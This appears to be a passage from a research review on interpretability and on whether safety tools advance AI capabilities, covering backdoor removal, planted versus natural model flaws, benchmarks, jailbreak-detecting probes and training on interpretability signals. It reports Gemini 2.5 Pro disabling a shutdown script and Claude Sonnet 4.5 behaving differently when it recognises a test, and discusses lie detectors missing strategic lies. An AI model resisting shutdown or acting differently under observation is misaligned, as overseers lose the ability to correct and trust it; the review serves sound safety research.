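The method therefore also grades explanations, without anyone having to judge whether they sound convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that an accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simple one allows a shorter proof.

The bound guarantees only a minimum *average* accuracy. A proof that the network is right on at least 99% of the 100 million lists would allow up to a million failures. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the proof would have to establish accuracy above 99.9999%.

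Gross and colleagues studied one-layer, attention-only transformers. The proofs were hard to scale mainly because small unexplained errors add up when the proof allows for the worst case of each one. They suggested replacing strict guarantees with estimates that are right in typical cases, and the 2026 work on random networks takes this approach. So far, proofs built from explanations are more useful for testing those explanations than for certifying a model that people use.

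### Training against harmful activations

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model to respond well to them. Latent adversarial training moves the search inside the network. The training program runs the model up to a chosen layer and looks for a small change to the activations that makes the final output as harmful as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the model responds acceptably despite the change. In symbols, the developer chooses weights θ to minimise the average over inputs *x* of

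max *L*(θ, *x*, δ), taken over changes δ no larger than ε,

where *L* measures how bad the output is.

Wu and Hilton point out that this can work even when the harmful input is hard to find. Nobody may be able to guess the phrase that triggers a backdoor, but the activations that represent its presence may differ only slightly from ordinary ones. If the search finds those activations, training can weaken the backdoor without anyone learning the phrase.

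The method supports the claim that a model withstands the strongest changes the search found, up to size ε. A better search might find a stronger change, and a real input might move the activations further than ε. Some of the changes may also correspond to no possible input, in which case some of the training is wasted on situations that can never arise. Researchers had applied the method to large language models by 2024, so it scales much further than proofs or rare-output estimates. But a developer using it in 2026 still needs a separate test of the trained model, such as an audit by people who had no part in the training.

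### Whether these tools are safer to develop

The argument for worst-case tools is strongest for audits, which leave the model unchanged. It is weaker for tools that also remove the failures they find, because reliability has commercial value.

Suppose an AI agent has to complete 1,000 steps without a serious mistake. If it makes such a mistake on one step in 1,000, it finishes 37% of its tasks (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a tool for worst-case behaviour reduces that rate to one step in 10,000, the agent finishes 90% of its tasks, so the tool has made it more capable.

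But mistakes that common show up in ordinary testing, and developers would fix them anyway. If the agent fails on one step in a million, it already finishes 99.9% of its tasks, so a perfect repair adds only 0.1 percentage points. Fixing a rarer failure improves average performance even less, although the worst consequences of that failure may be just as bad. A researcher who wants to follow the norm should therefore work on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Companies in medicine or self-driving cars would still pay for this work, since a single failure can be unacceptable, and the work could bring AI into wider use without making it better at tasks in general.

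The calculations on random networks are the clearest exception. Developers train networks by sampling data and measuring the error, and Wu and colleagues present their method as a more efficient way to estimate that error. They discuss how it could make training more efficient when rare events dominate the loss, and have already used it to train one small network to imitate another. If it worked for ordinary training of useful networks, it would clearly be a capability advance. The method currently needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for human language, and it works less well on deep networks. The work seems worth doing because few other approaches could deal with failures that no search can find. But it deserves a fresh assessment when it moves from random networks to trained ones, even though its purpose is safety.

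These tools may also help attackers. An attacker and an auditor both want inputs that make a model fail, and the most successful methods in the 2023 image study came from research on attacks. Helping attackers is a different harm from advancing capabilities, so a project could follow the norm and still be dangerous.

Defenders can search for failures and repair them before release, and they can use tools that read activations, which an attacker limited to a chat window cannot. They lose both advantages once a developer publishes the weights, because attackers can then use the same tools and the developer cannot recall the copies. Importance sampling produces examples of inputs that cause the failure, whereas extrapolation from activations gives only a probability, so extrapolation gives an attacker less to use when either method would answer the question.

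### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers plant flaws so that they know what a tool should find, but a tool that finds planted flaws may miss those that arise on their own. Casper and colleagues raised this worry in 2023, noting that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

The best evidence on this comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to give the range of numbers that a short function called randomNum(max, min) could return, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake once in 30 answers, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

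They then gave AI agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. The result held with agents from three companies, and also after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings.

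Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour leaves concepts active where they do not belong. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for an active concept that does not appear in the conversation. A natural mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, so no active concept looks out of place. The tools generally showed both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The descriptions from one tool, which puts activations into ordinary language, stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

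How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into a model's normal training, and much harder when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

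Planting a flaw can also damage the model and make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed more of the planted quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A low score may mean that the tool is weak or that the test model is damaged. Planted-flaw tests can make a tool look better or worse than it is, so a fixed discount cannot correct their scores.

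A wrong score matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a tool that never raises false alarms finds 80% of planted flaws. If it also found 80% of natural flaws, the chance that a model still had one after a clean audit would be 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2%. If it finds only 20% of natural flaws, the chance is 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8%. A company that relied on the score for planted flaws would underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

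Defenders of testing with planted flaws have good replies. Casper and colleagues claimed only that trojans provide a basic sanity check. Attackers can also plant real flaws by tampering with training data, and for those flaws the test is close to the real task. The study of natural behaviours had limits too. Its agents could read activations but not change them, and it covered only behaviours that someone could explain by editing a prompt. People most need interpretability when no prompt edit could establish why a model behaves as it does, for example when they suspect that it behaves well because it has recognised a test.

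Another reply is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested a hypothesis. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but they show why researchers need to compare a tool's results with what an auditor could have worked out without it.

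Researchers can also make planted flaws more realistic. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on examples alone, and then moving the trained model part of the way back towards the original. The final weights are (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁, where *W*₀ is the original weights, *W*₁ is the weights after training, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1 chosen so that the flaw remains but most of the damage disappears. They built models this way with biases that a medical system might plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. A team developing an auditing tool could test it on such models and on flaws planted in several other ways, and then on natural behaviours whose causes experiments have confirmed. It should report the results separately, since an average would hide the kind of flaw that the tool misses.

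## Measuring progress without rewarding capability

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what a tool should find, but most interpretability research has no known answer to check against. Readers must decide whether to believe a proposed account of how a network does something, so the field needs measurements that help distinguish true accounts from ones that are only plausible. Under the norm, those measurements should also not reward researchers for building more capable models.

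### Why plausible explanations need testing

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. Both studies looked at small networks that had learned to combine permutations, or reorderings of objects. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The next year, Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets whose members have something in common, such as moving the third object to first place.

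A third study later found that each explanation was partly right, and that the two sets of results could not be compared because the methods differed. The researchers tested a combined explanation by turning it into a proof, as Gross and colleagues had done for their small networks. For permutations of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not prove anything useful from the earlier explanations alone. Reviewers had found both explanations credible, and only measurement showed how much they left out.

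Small choices of method can change what a study finds. In a common experiment, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another and measure how the output changes. Lan and colleagues note that the ranking of important components can flip depending on whether they measure probabilities or the raw scores used to compute them.

Hand-picked examples make errors harder to spot. Suppose an explanation of a neuron is right for 60% of inputs. A researcher who picks ten inputs that fit can still show readers ten successes. Ten random inputs would all fit only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so ten successes on random inputs would be evidence that an explanation is right more than 60% of the time. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete samples and reporting the failures. They also recommend running a method on a network with scrambled weights, where it should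 find nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that researchers show that people can understand an explanation more often than they show that it is faithful to the network, which favours persuasive explanations over true ones.

### Networks with a known mechanism

The most direct way to test an interpretability method is to give it a network whose mechanism is already known. Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released a compiler for this purpose, Tracr, in 2023. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The interpretability method should then recover the program from the weights.

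Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may succeed on them and fail on a real model. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of transformers that they trained instead of compiling. Their training procedure forces chosen parts of a network to carry out the steps of a known program, which produces more natural weights. A method that fails on these networks probably has a serious fault, but one that succeeds may not work on a large language model, because the networks are still small and their tasks simple. Building a more capable model cannot raise a method's score, since the network and the right answer are both fixed.

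### Faithfulness

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers test whether a proposed circuit can perform a task without the rest of the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardised this test across four tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model must complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

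To test a circuit, the researchers leave it running on this sentence and replace the activations everywhere else with those from an altered sentence. If the altered sentence has Mary giving the apple, its right answer is "John". They then measure *m*, which in this case is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

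where ∅ means that they have replaced the activations everywhere, including inside the circuit.

Suppose the whole network gives *m* = 4. With all its activations replaced, it ranks "John" higher and gives *m* = −4. With only the circuit intact, it gives *m* = 2. Then *f* = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three-quarters of the difference.

A bigger circuit usually scores higher on faithfulness, and the whole network always scores 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They then computed both the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best.

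A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that were making the network worse at the task. A score above 1 increases the area under the curve, so a researcher could improve that metric by finding a part of the network that outperforms the whole. The distance from 1 counts such a score as an error, because the circuit no longer behaves like the network it is supposed to explain. The distance is therefore the safer choice for anyone following the norm against advancing capabilities.

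Random circuits had distances of about 0.7, while the best method for each task and model scored between 0.00 and 0.18. Mueller and colleagues take such differences as evidence of real progress in the field. They also trained a network with a known circuit for the sentence task, using the approach behind InterpBench, and checked how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the network's other connections.

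| Method | Known circuit: quality of ranking (1 is perfect) | GPT-2: distance from the full model (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replace activations one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Approximate those effects using gradients (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Compare activations without replacing any | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Replacing activations one connection at a time gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have done poorly because they ran it on fewer examples. The two results also come from different networks, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on one kind of test.

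The benchmark also tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular quantity. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a method has found where a model stores the carry, copying the activations there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer, compared with 58% for ordinary neurons and 55% for features from sparse autoencoders. Across the tasks, Mueller and colleagues found autoencoder features no better than neurons.

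A high average faithfulness score can hide cases that an explanation doesn't cover. A circuit that fully explains 95 sentences and fails completely on five can average 0.95, and those five may be the ones an auditor cares about. In the tests of stored quantities, Mueller and colleagues removed every example the model got wrong, so those scores contain no information about how it makes mistakes. Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour equally well, in which case faithfulness alone cannot identify the right one.

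### The quality of autoencoder features

Researchers have mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activations while keeping few features active. One common score has the same form as faithfulness. If *H* is the model's prediction error,

loss recovered = (*H*(reconstructed) − *H*(zeroed)) / (*H*(original) − *H*(zeroed)),

where "zeroed" means that the researchers have set the activations to zero.

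Suppose the original error is 2.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 12.0, and using the reconstruction gives 2.3. The score is (2.3 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0) = 0.97. It is close to 1 only because zeroing the activations does so much damage, and an increase of 0.3 in prediction error is serious for a language model.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature at a time, yet explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. These percentages may not carry over to language models, whose activations may be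 structured differently.

SAEBench therefore uses eight measures. One measures feature absorption, in which a feature fails to respond to some examples of its concept because more specific features respond instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S might respond to only 95% of them. Another tests whether changing a few features can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still associates Paris with the French language. Karvonen and colleagues applied the measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

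Averages can mislead here too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team noted in 2025 that researchers usually average interpretability scores over features without weighting them by how often each feature is active. Suppose an autoencoder has 99 clear features that are each active on one token in 10,000, and one obscure feature that is active on half of all tokens. On the usual measure, 99% of its features are clear, but those features account for only about 2% of the activity a user would see.

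SAEBench mainly ranks autoencoders against one another. On several of its tasks, methods that don't use an autoencoder outperform every autoencoder, so a team could move up the ranking without producing anything worth using.

### Usefulness against simple baselines

To find out whether a method is worth using, researchers must compare it with the easiest alternative. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for detecting whether a text involves a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and for steering a model to include the concept in its answers. It used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency.

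The overall score was the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is low if any one rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. Any rating of zero makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model repeat "bridge" in broken sentences.

For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the average activations for texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and look for the resulting direction. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

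Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly disagree. AxBench relied on feature descriptions written by a language model, and many of them may have been wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people had put on posts in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. This suggests that AxBench underestimated how well the features themselves can steer a model. But the new method needs labelled examples, so it loses the main advantage of autoencoders, which is that nobody has to specify the concepts in advance.

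Google DeepMind's negative result came from a task closer to oversight. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks. They expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, because it would be less able to learn irrelevant details. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 examples and tested them on other datasets with other jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

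The ordinary probes were almost perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to discard relevant information, since an ordinary probe did worse when given the reconstructed activations. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

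The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team could then clean the data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws. Across a range of difficult detection tasks, it found no way of adding autoencoders to other methods that consistently improved on those methods alone. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that early results often looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

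In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that, in his team's experience, autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when nobody knows what is going on, but do worse than probes and other simple methods when someone already knows which concept to look for. Most of these negative results concern known concepts, so they are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to explore an unfamiliar model.

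### Usefulness as the standard

These disappointments changed how Nanda's team measures its work. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had improved their reconstruction scores, but it could not say what a lower error would let anyone do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* now advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, find a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

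In one investigation, researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They had planned to use more complicated tools on the model's internals if necessary, but stopped because they had an answer.

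Examining the model's internals helped in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised its rate of misbehaviour from zero to about 8%. A direction computed from a single pair of prompts worked better than the other methods, including autoencoders.

A task can become a bad guide once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score and still miss every strategic lie. *Balancing rigor and utility* endorses the change but describes this as a risk throughout the approach. A commenter on the original post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so demanding early usefulness might prevent important discoveries. The Google DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their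 curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes a similar standard for the whole field. Research is actionable if its insights lead to decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. The paper's checklist includes naming a problem and an audience, proposing specific actions, trying them out, and using realistic models and data. A method should also beat standard baselines such as prompting, work in varied settings and leave unrelated capabilities undamaged. The paper criticises researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which it calls "grading on a curve".

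The framework in *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes usefulness, meaning whether people can use the explanation, as one of five standards for judging a method. The other four are whether the method credits the right components, how much of the behaviour those components account for, whether the findings survive changes such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt, and whether the components cause the behaviour.

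The test of causes shows why one number is rarely enough. Suppose a model scores 80 on some behaviour. Disabling a component reduces the score to 20, so the component's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Disabling everything else leaves a score of only 16, so its sufficiency is 16/80 = 0.2. The model needs this component but also relies heavily on others, so reporting only necessity would exaggerate its role. Under the framework, researchers should therefore report results on all five standards, including the unfavourable ones. Its developers admit that this may be too demanding for large studies and that nobody has a principled way to set a passing score.

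Lan and colleagues want people to keep checking results after publication. They propose a shared platform for replications, failed attempts and criticisms, which currently get lost in forum threads and private messages. Researchers would develop guidelines from what worked there and record which experiments each claim depends on. If a replication failed, they could then see which later claims were in doubt. Biologists and medical researchers already share similar standards for reporting and evidence. The platform would need many volunteers, and its value is unproven, but checking an explanation does not make a model more capable.

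### Where usefulness strains the norm

A reconstruction score is highest when a method perfectly reproduces the existing model, but usefulness has no such limit. If researchers judge a method by how well the resulting model performs, they reward any method that makes models better.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts this openly. The paper notes that some people regard safety as the only proper goal and performance gains as a dual-use problem, but it argues for counting both safety and performance gains as successes. Its examples include a robot-learning method that achieved leading results with 33% of the original training data, and a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by sending each question to a suitable model. Both are capability advances as the norm defines them. The paper also credits induction heads with directly influencing Mamba's design. A supporter of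 the norm would count that influence as a harm, but under the actionability standard it is an example for others to follow.

The checklist's rule about unrelated capabilities doesn't solve this problem, because it penalises methods that make a model worse at other things but allows methods that make it better at everything.

Even a team that cares mainly about safety can end up with a capability score. One project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers aimed to understand what a model learns when developers train it to reason. The team found that the original model could already backtrack from a mistake but was bad at judging when to do so. They tested this by letting the original model write the answers and using the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. They measured success by how much of the reasoning model's performance this combination recovered. That is a good test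 of the explanation, with the existing reasoning model as a reference point, but anyone looking for a cheaper way to make a model reason would also want to raise that number.

A score can also change because the model is more capable, without any progress in interpretability. AxBench's overall rating includes relevance and fluency, so a model that writes better will tend to score higher with the same steering method. Jørgensen and Hansen used only the concept rating when they checked their labels, because the overall rating partly reflects the model's own abilities. Prompting also tends to work better on models that follow instructions well, so an unchanged interpretability method can look worse every year when compared with prompting.

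Usefulness is still worth measuring despite these problems. Without it, the field might have spent several more years improving reconstruction scores. The solution is to be selective about which uses count. One way to choose is to ask whether a developer who cared only about selling a better model would want the score to rise. That developer would want higher coding accuracy, but would gain much less from knowing how often auditors can predict a model's secret misbehaviour.

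Some of the five-part framework's measures already work this way. It measures an explanation's utility as how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. If those rates are 75% and 60%, the utility is 15 percentage points. Measuring this doesn't require changing the model. The framework also measures how many errors people can fix with an explanation, which fits the norm if the errors are hidden safety failures, but not if they are wrong answers to mathematics questions.

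### A procedure for choosing and reporting a metric

A team building a probe to detect requests for help with serious crimes can use the published advice for much of its evaluation, but has to work out some steps from the norm itself.

The team should begin with a task that is useful mainly for oversight. Google DeepMind's advice to start from a safety goal supports this. Excluding tasks that mainly improve products is an inference from the norm and is not in the actionability checklist or the five-part framework. Catching criminal requests qualifies because the probe gives the developer information about the requests without changing the model.

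Next, the team needs a strong baseline that ignores the model's internals, such as another language model that reads only the text of each request. The checklist, the framework and Google DeepMind all recommend such baselines. The team should put as much effort into improving the baseline as the probe, since many of the early successes for autoencoders came from comparisons with weak baselines.

The team should report the worst case beside the mean. The framework asks for failure cases and Bereska and Gavves ask for tools that analyse worst-case performance, but putting the two numbers side by side is an inference from their advice. Suppose the team tests ten ways of disguising a request and gets these invented results:

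| Detector | Average caught | Caught under the worst disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 97% | 70% |
| Text-only baseline | 95% | 88% |

The probe does better on average, but a criminal who finds its weak spot will get through 30% of the time. The baseline would be safer if the team could use only one.

The worst result is also the most likely to be due to bad luck. If a detector really catches 95% of requests under every disguise and the team tests 20 requests for each, there is about a 54% chance that it will catch 85% or fewer for at least one disguise. The team can avoid this by using half of the examples to find the worst disguise and the other half to measure its detection rate. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of split in AxBench to choose how strongly to steer.

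A hidden test set keeps people from tuning a method to the questions. MIB publishes one test set for development and keeps another private for the final ranking. The private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones. For the probe, someone outside the team could collect new disguises and run the test once.

Finally, the team should report general capability separately from safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both, and keeping the scores separate is an inference from their concern about capability externalities. The probe doesn't change the model, so the team can just state that. For a method that does change the model, the team should report general task results and running costs before and after the change. Suppose one method raises a safety score from 60 to 62 and a capability score from 70 to 80, while another raises safety from 60 to 68 and leaves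 capability at 70. The average of the two scores rises by 6 points for the first method and 4 for the second, so a team that published only the average would choose the method that improved safety less.

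## Deciding whether to use interpretability in training

A developer can use a probe to detect requests for help with crimes without changing the model. A developer could also train on interpretability, which means using readings of a model's internals to decide what the model learns. In 2026, whether to do this became the sharpest dispute over the norm.

Critics have two worries, and a project can raise either one without the other. The first is that training on interpretability gives developers a better or cheaper way to build models, which is what the norm forbids. The second is that it spoils the held-out check, an interpretability tool that developers keep out of training so they can use it to test the finished model independently. For example, using a probe to teach a model to write tidier code would advance capabilities but would probably do little to hinder people looking for deception.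 Training a model with a lie detector might make the detector unreliable without improving the model's capabilities.

### Goodfire's "intentional design"

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposed in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) that developers look at what each training example would teach the model and choose which parts to keep. He calls this intentional design.

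His example is a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the network should change to reduce its error on each text (the gradient) and then makes a small change in that direction. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

To split the update into labelled parts, McGrath uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a direction *v* in the activations and a label in ordinary language. If *a*ₜ is how active the feature is at token *t*, and *g*ₜ is the gradient at that point, then

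score of the feature = average over all tokens of *a*ₜ(*v* · *g*ₜ).

If a text has two tokens, and the pirate feature has an activation of 2 on the first, where *v* · *g* is 0.3, and is inactive on the second, the feature's score is (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. The example would most change the features with large scores. In McGrath's example, these included features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had meant to teach. A developer who wanted the mathematics without the pirate speech could use the features' labels to pick out the unwanted parts. McGrath also imagines a language model with a written set of principles making this choice for every example.

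McGrath reports that deleting the pirate-speech direction from each update doesn't stop the model from learning pirate speech, because training on the same data still rewards it and the model finds another way to represent it. He therefore adopts the principle of not fighting gradient descent, which means the method has to change what training rewards instead of blocking one way of learning it. He admits that new training data without pirate speech would also solve this toy problem, but his approach would need no extra data.

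McGrath also thinks intentional design gives interpretability a good metric, which is whether researchers can use their tools to make training produce the results they want. He considers this worth "hill-climbing on" even with imperfect measures, because most proposed benchmarks seem to him to measure proxies with no clear connection to outcomes that matter. As with other measures of usefulness, the safety of this one depends on which results people choose. A team can do well on it by removing sycophancy or by getting a model to learn more mathematics from the same data.

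The second use is clearly part of the plan. McGrath expects models to learn from fewer examples and developers to get much more out of their computing power. If he is right, intentional design will be a capability advance, since the same result will take less data and compute. He writes that he does not want to create superintelligence through AI that improves itself, and that Goodfire is not trying to do so. Goodfire aims at scientific discovery, using models that outperform people in a single field. His statement satisfies the norm only if the norm is about aims; if it is about effects, what other developers would do with a more efficient way to train matters more.

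### Removing the reason to learn something

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, developed the idea further in June in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They studied preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. They use autoencoder features to find concepts that are significantly more common in the preferred answers, and a developer then decides before training which of these the model should learn. With this method, they found that Dolci, a widely used open dataset, taught models an unwanted behavior, as models became easier to jailbreak after training on it.

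The theory behind the method starts from a standard result. If developers train a model π₀ to earn a reward *r*, with a penalty β for moving away from its original behaviour, the ideal outcome is

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. Imagine two equally good answers, one of them flattering, that the original model gives equally often. If raters' habits add one point of reward for flattery and β is 1, the trained model will prefer the flattering answer by *e* to 1, and so give it 73% of the time. Subtracting one point for flattery brings the figure back to 50%.

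Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to remove such a lesson. For pirate speech they would work as follows.

- Data filtering removes the examples, or the words within them, in which pirate speech accounts for the preference.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to talk like a pirate during training and leaves it out afterwards.
- Activation steering pushes the activations towards pirate speech during training and stops afterwards.
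- Reward shaping subtracts a score for pirate speech from the reward.

Inoculation prompting and steering are the clearest examples of methods that don't work against gradient descent. If the training examples are written in pirate speech, for instance, the instruction or steering already makes the model talk that way, so training on them changes its weights little in that respect.

To test all four methods, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model so that it would pick up traits such as overconfidence or formality. The methods substantially reduced the traits, though filtering out individual words was less reliable for broad traits. The researchers had planted these traits and knew what to look for.

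The four methods pose different risks to the held-out check. With inoculation prompting, a developer can use the interpretability tool only to find the problem, then fix it with a sentence in the prompt. With reward shaping, a developer can include the tool's score in the reward, which is what critics object to most. Bhalla and colleagues also reversed the methods to strengthen traits, in order to improve a model's safeguards and make it more playful, but the technique is not limited to such uses.

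### Features as rewards

The most detailed experiment so far concerns hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact. Checking claims takes a lot of work because a person or another model has to look each one up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to check claims with less work when training Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

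The team had Gemma answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the factual claims in the answers and used web search to judge whether they were true. From these labels, they trained two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the words that make up a claim, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's judgments, grade the retractions and corrections.

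Training then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. The reward was

legibility × relevance × probe score,

with the original Gemma judging the first two from the text. A correction that pleased the probe but made no sense would therefore earn little.

The team ran the grading probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model in training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, explains that gradients cannot flow through the probes in this arrangement. The model can raise its score only by writing different text, because the probes don't take its own activations as input.

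The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. For each correction, the system also generated 32 candidates and kept the one the probes scored highest. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, Gemma without this training had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so a good part of the benefit did not require training on interpretability.

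General performance hardly moved.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| Factual claims per long answer | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The last row rules out the easiest trick, which is for the model to make fewer claims. So the trained model passes the before-and-after test for capability, but the method could still advance capabilities. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. A cheap judge for tasks without checkable answers would be useful to any developer. Prasad and colleagues would like to apply the method next to sycophancy, and to making code and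 reasoning shorter without loss of performance. Shorter reasoning makes a model cheaper to run, so that project would aim directly at a capability advance.

The probes still worked after training. The grading probes selected equally good corrections when the team ran them on the trained model instead of the frozen copy. The probe for false claims, which was not used in the reward, found 56% of the false claims in the trained model, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false.

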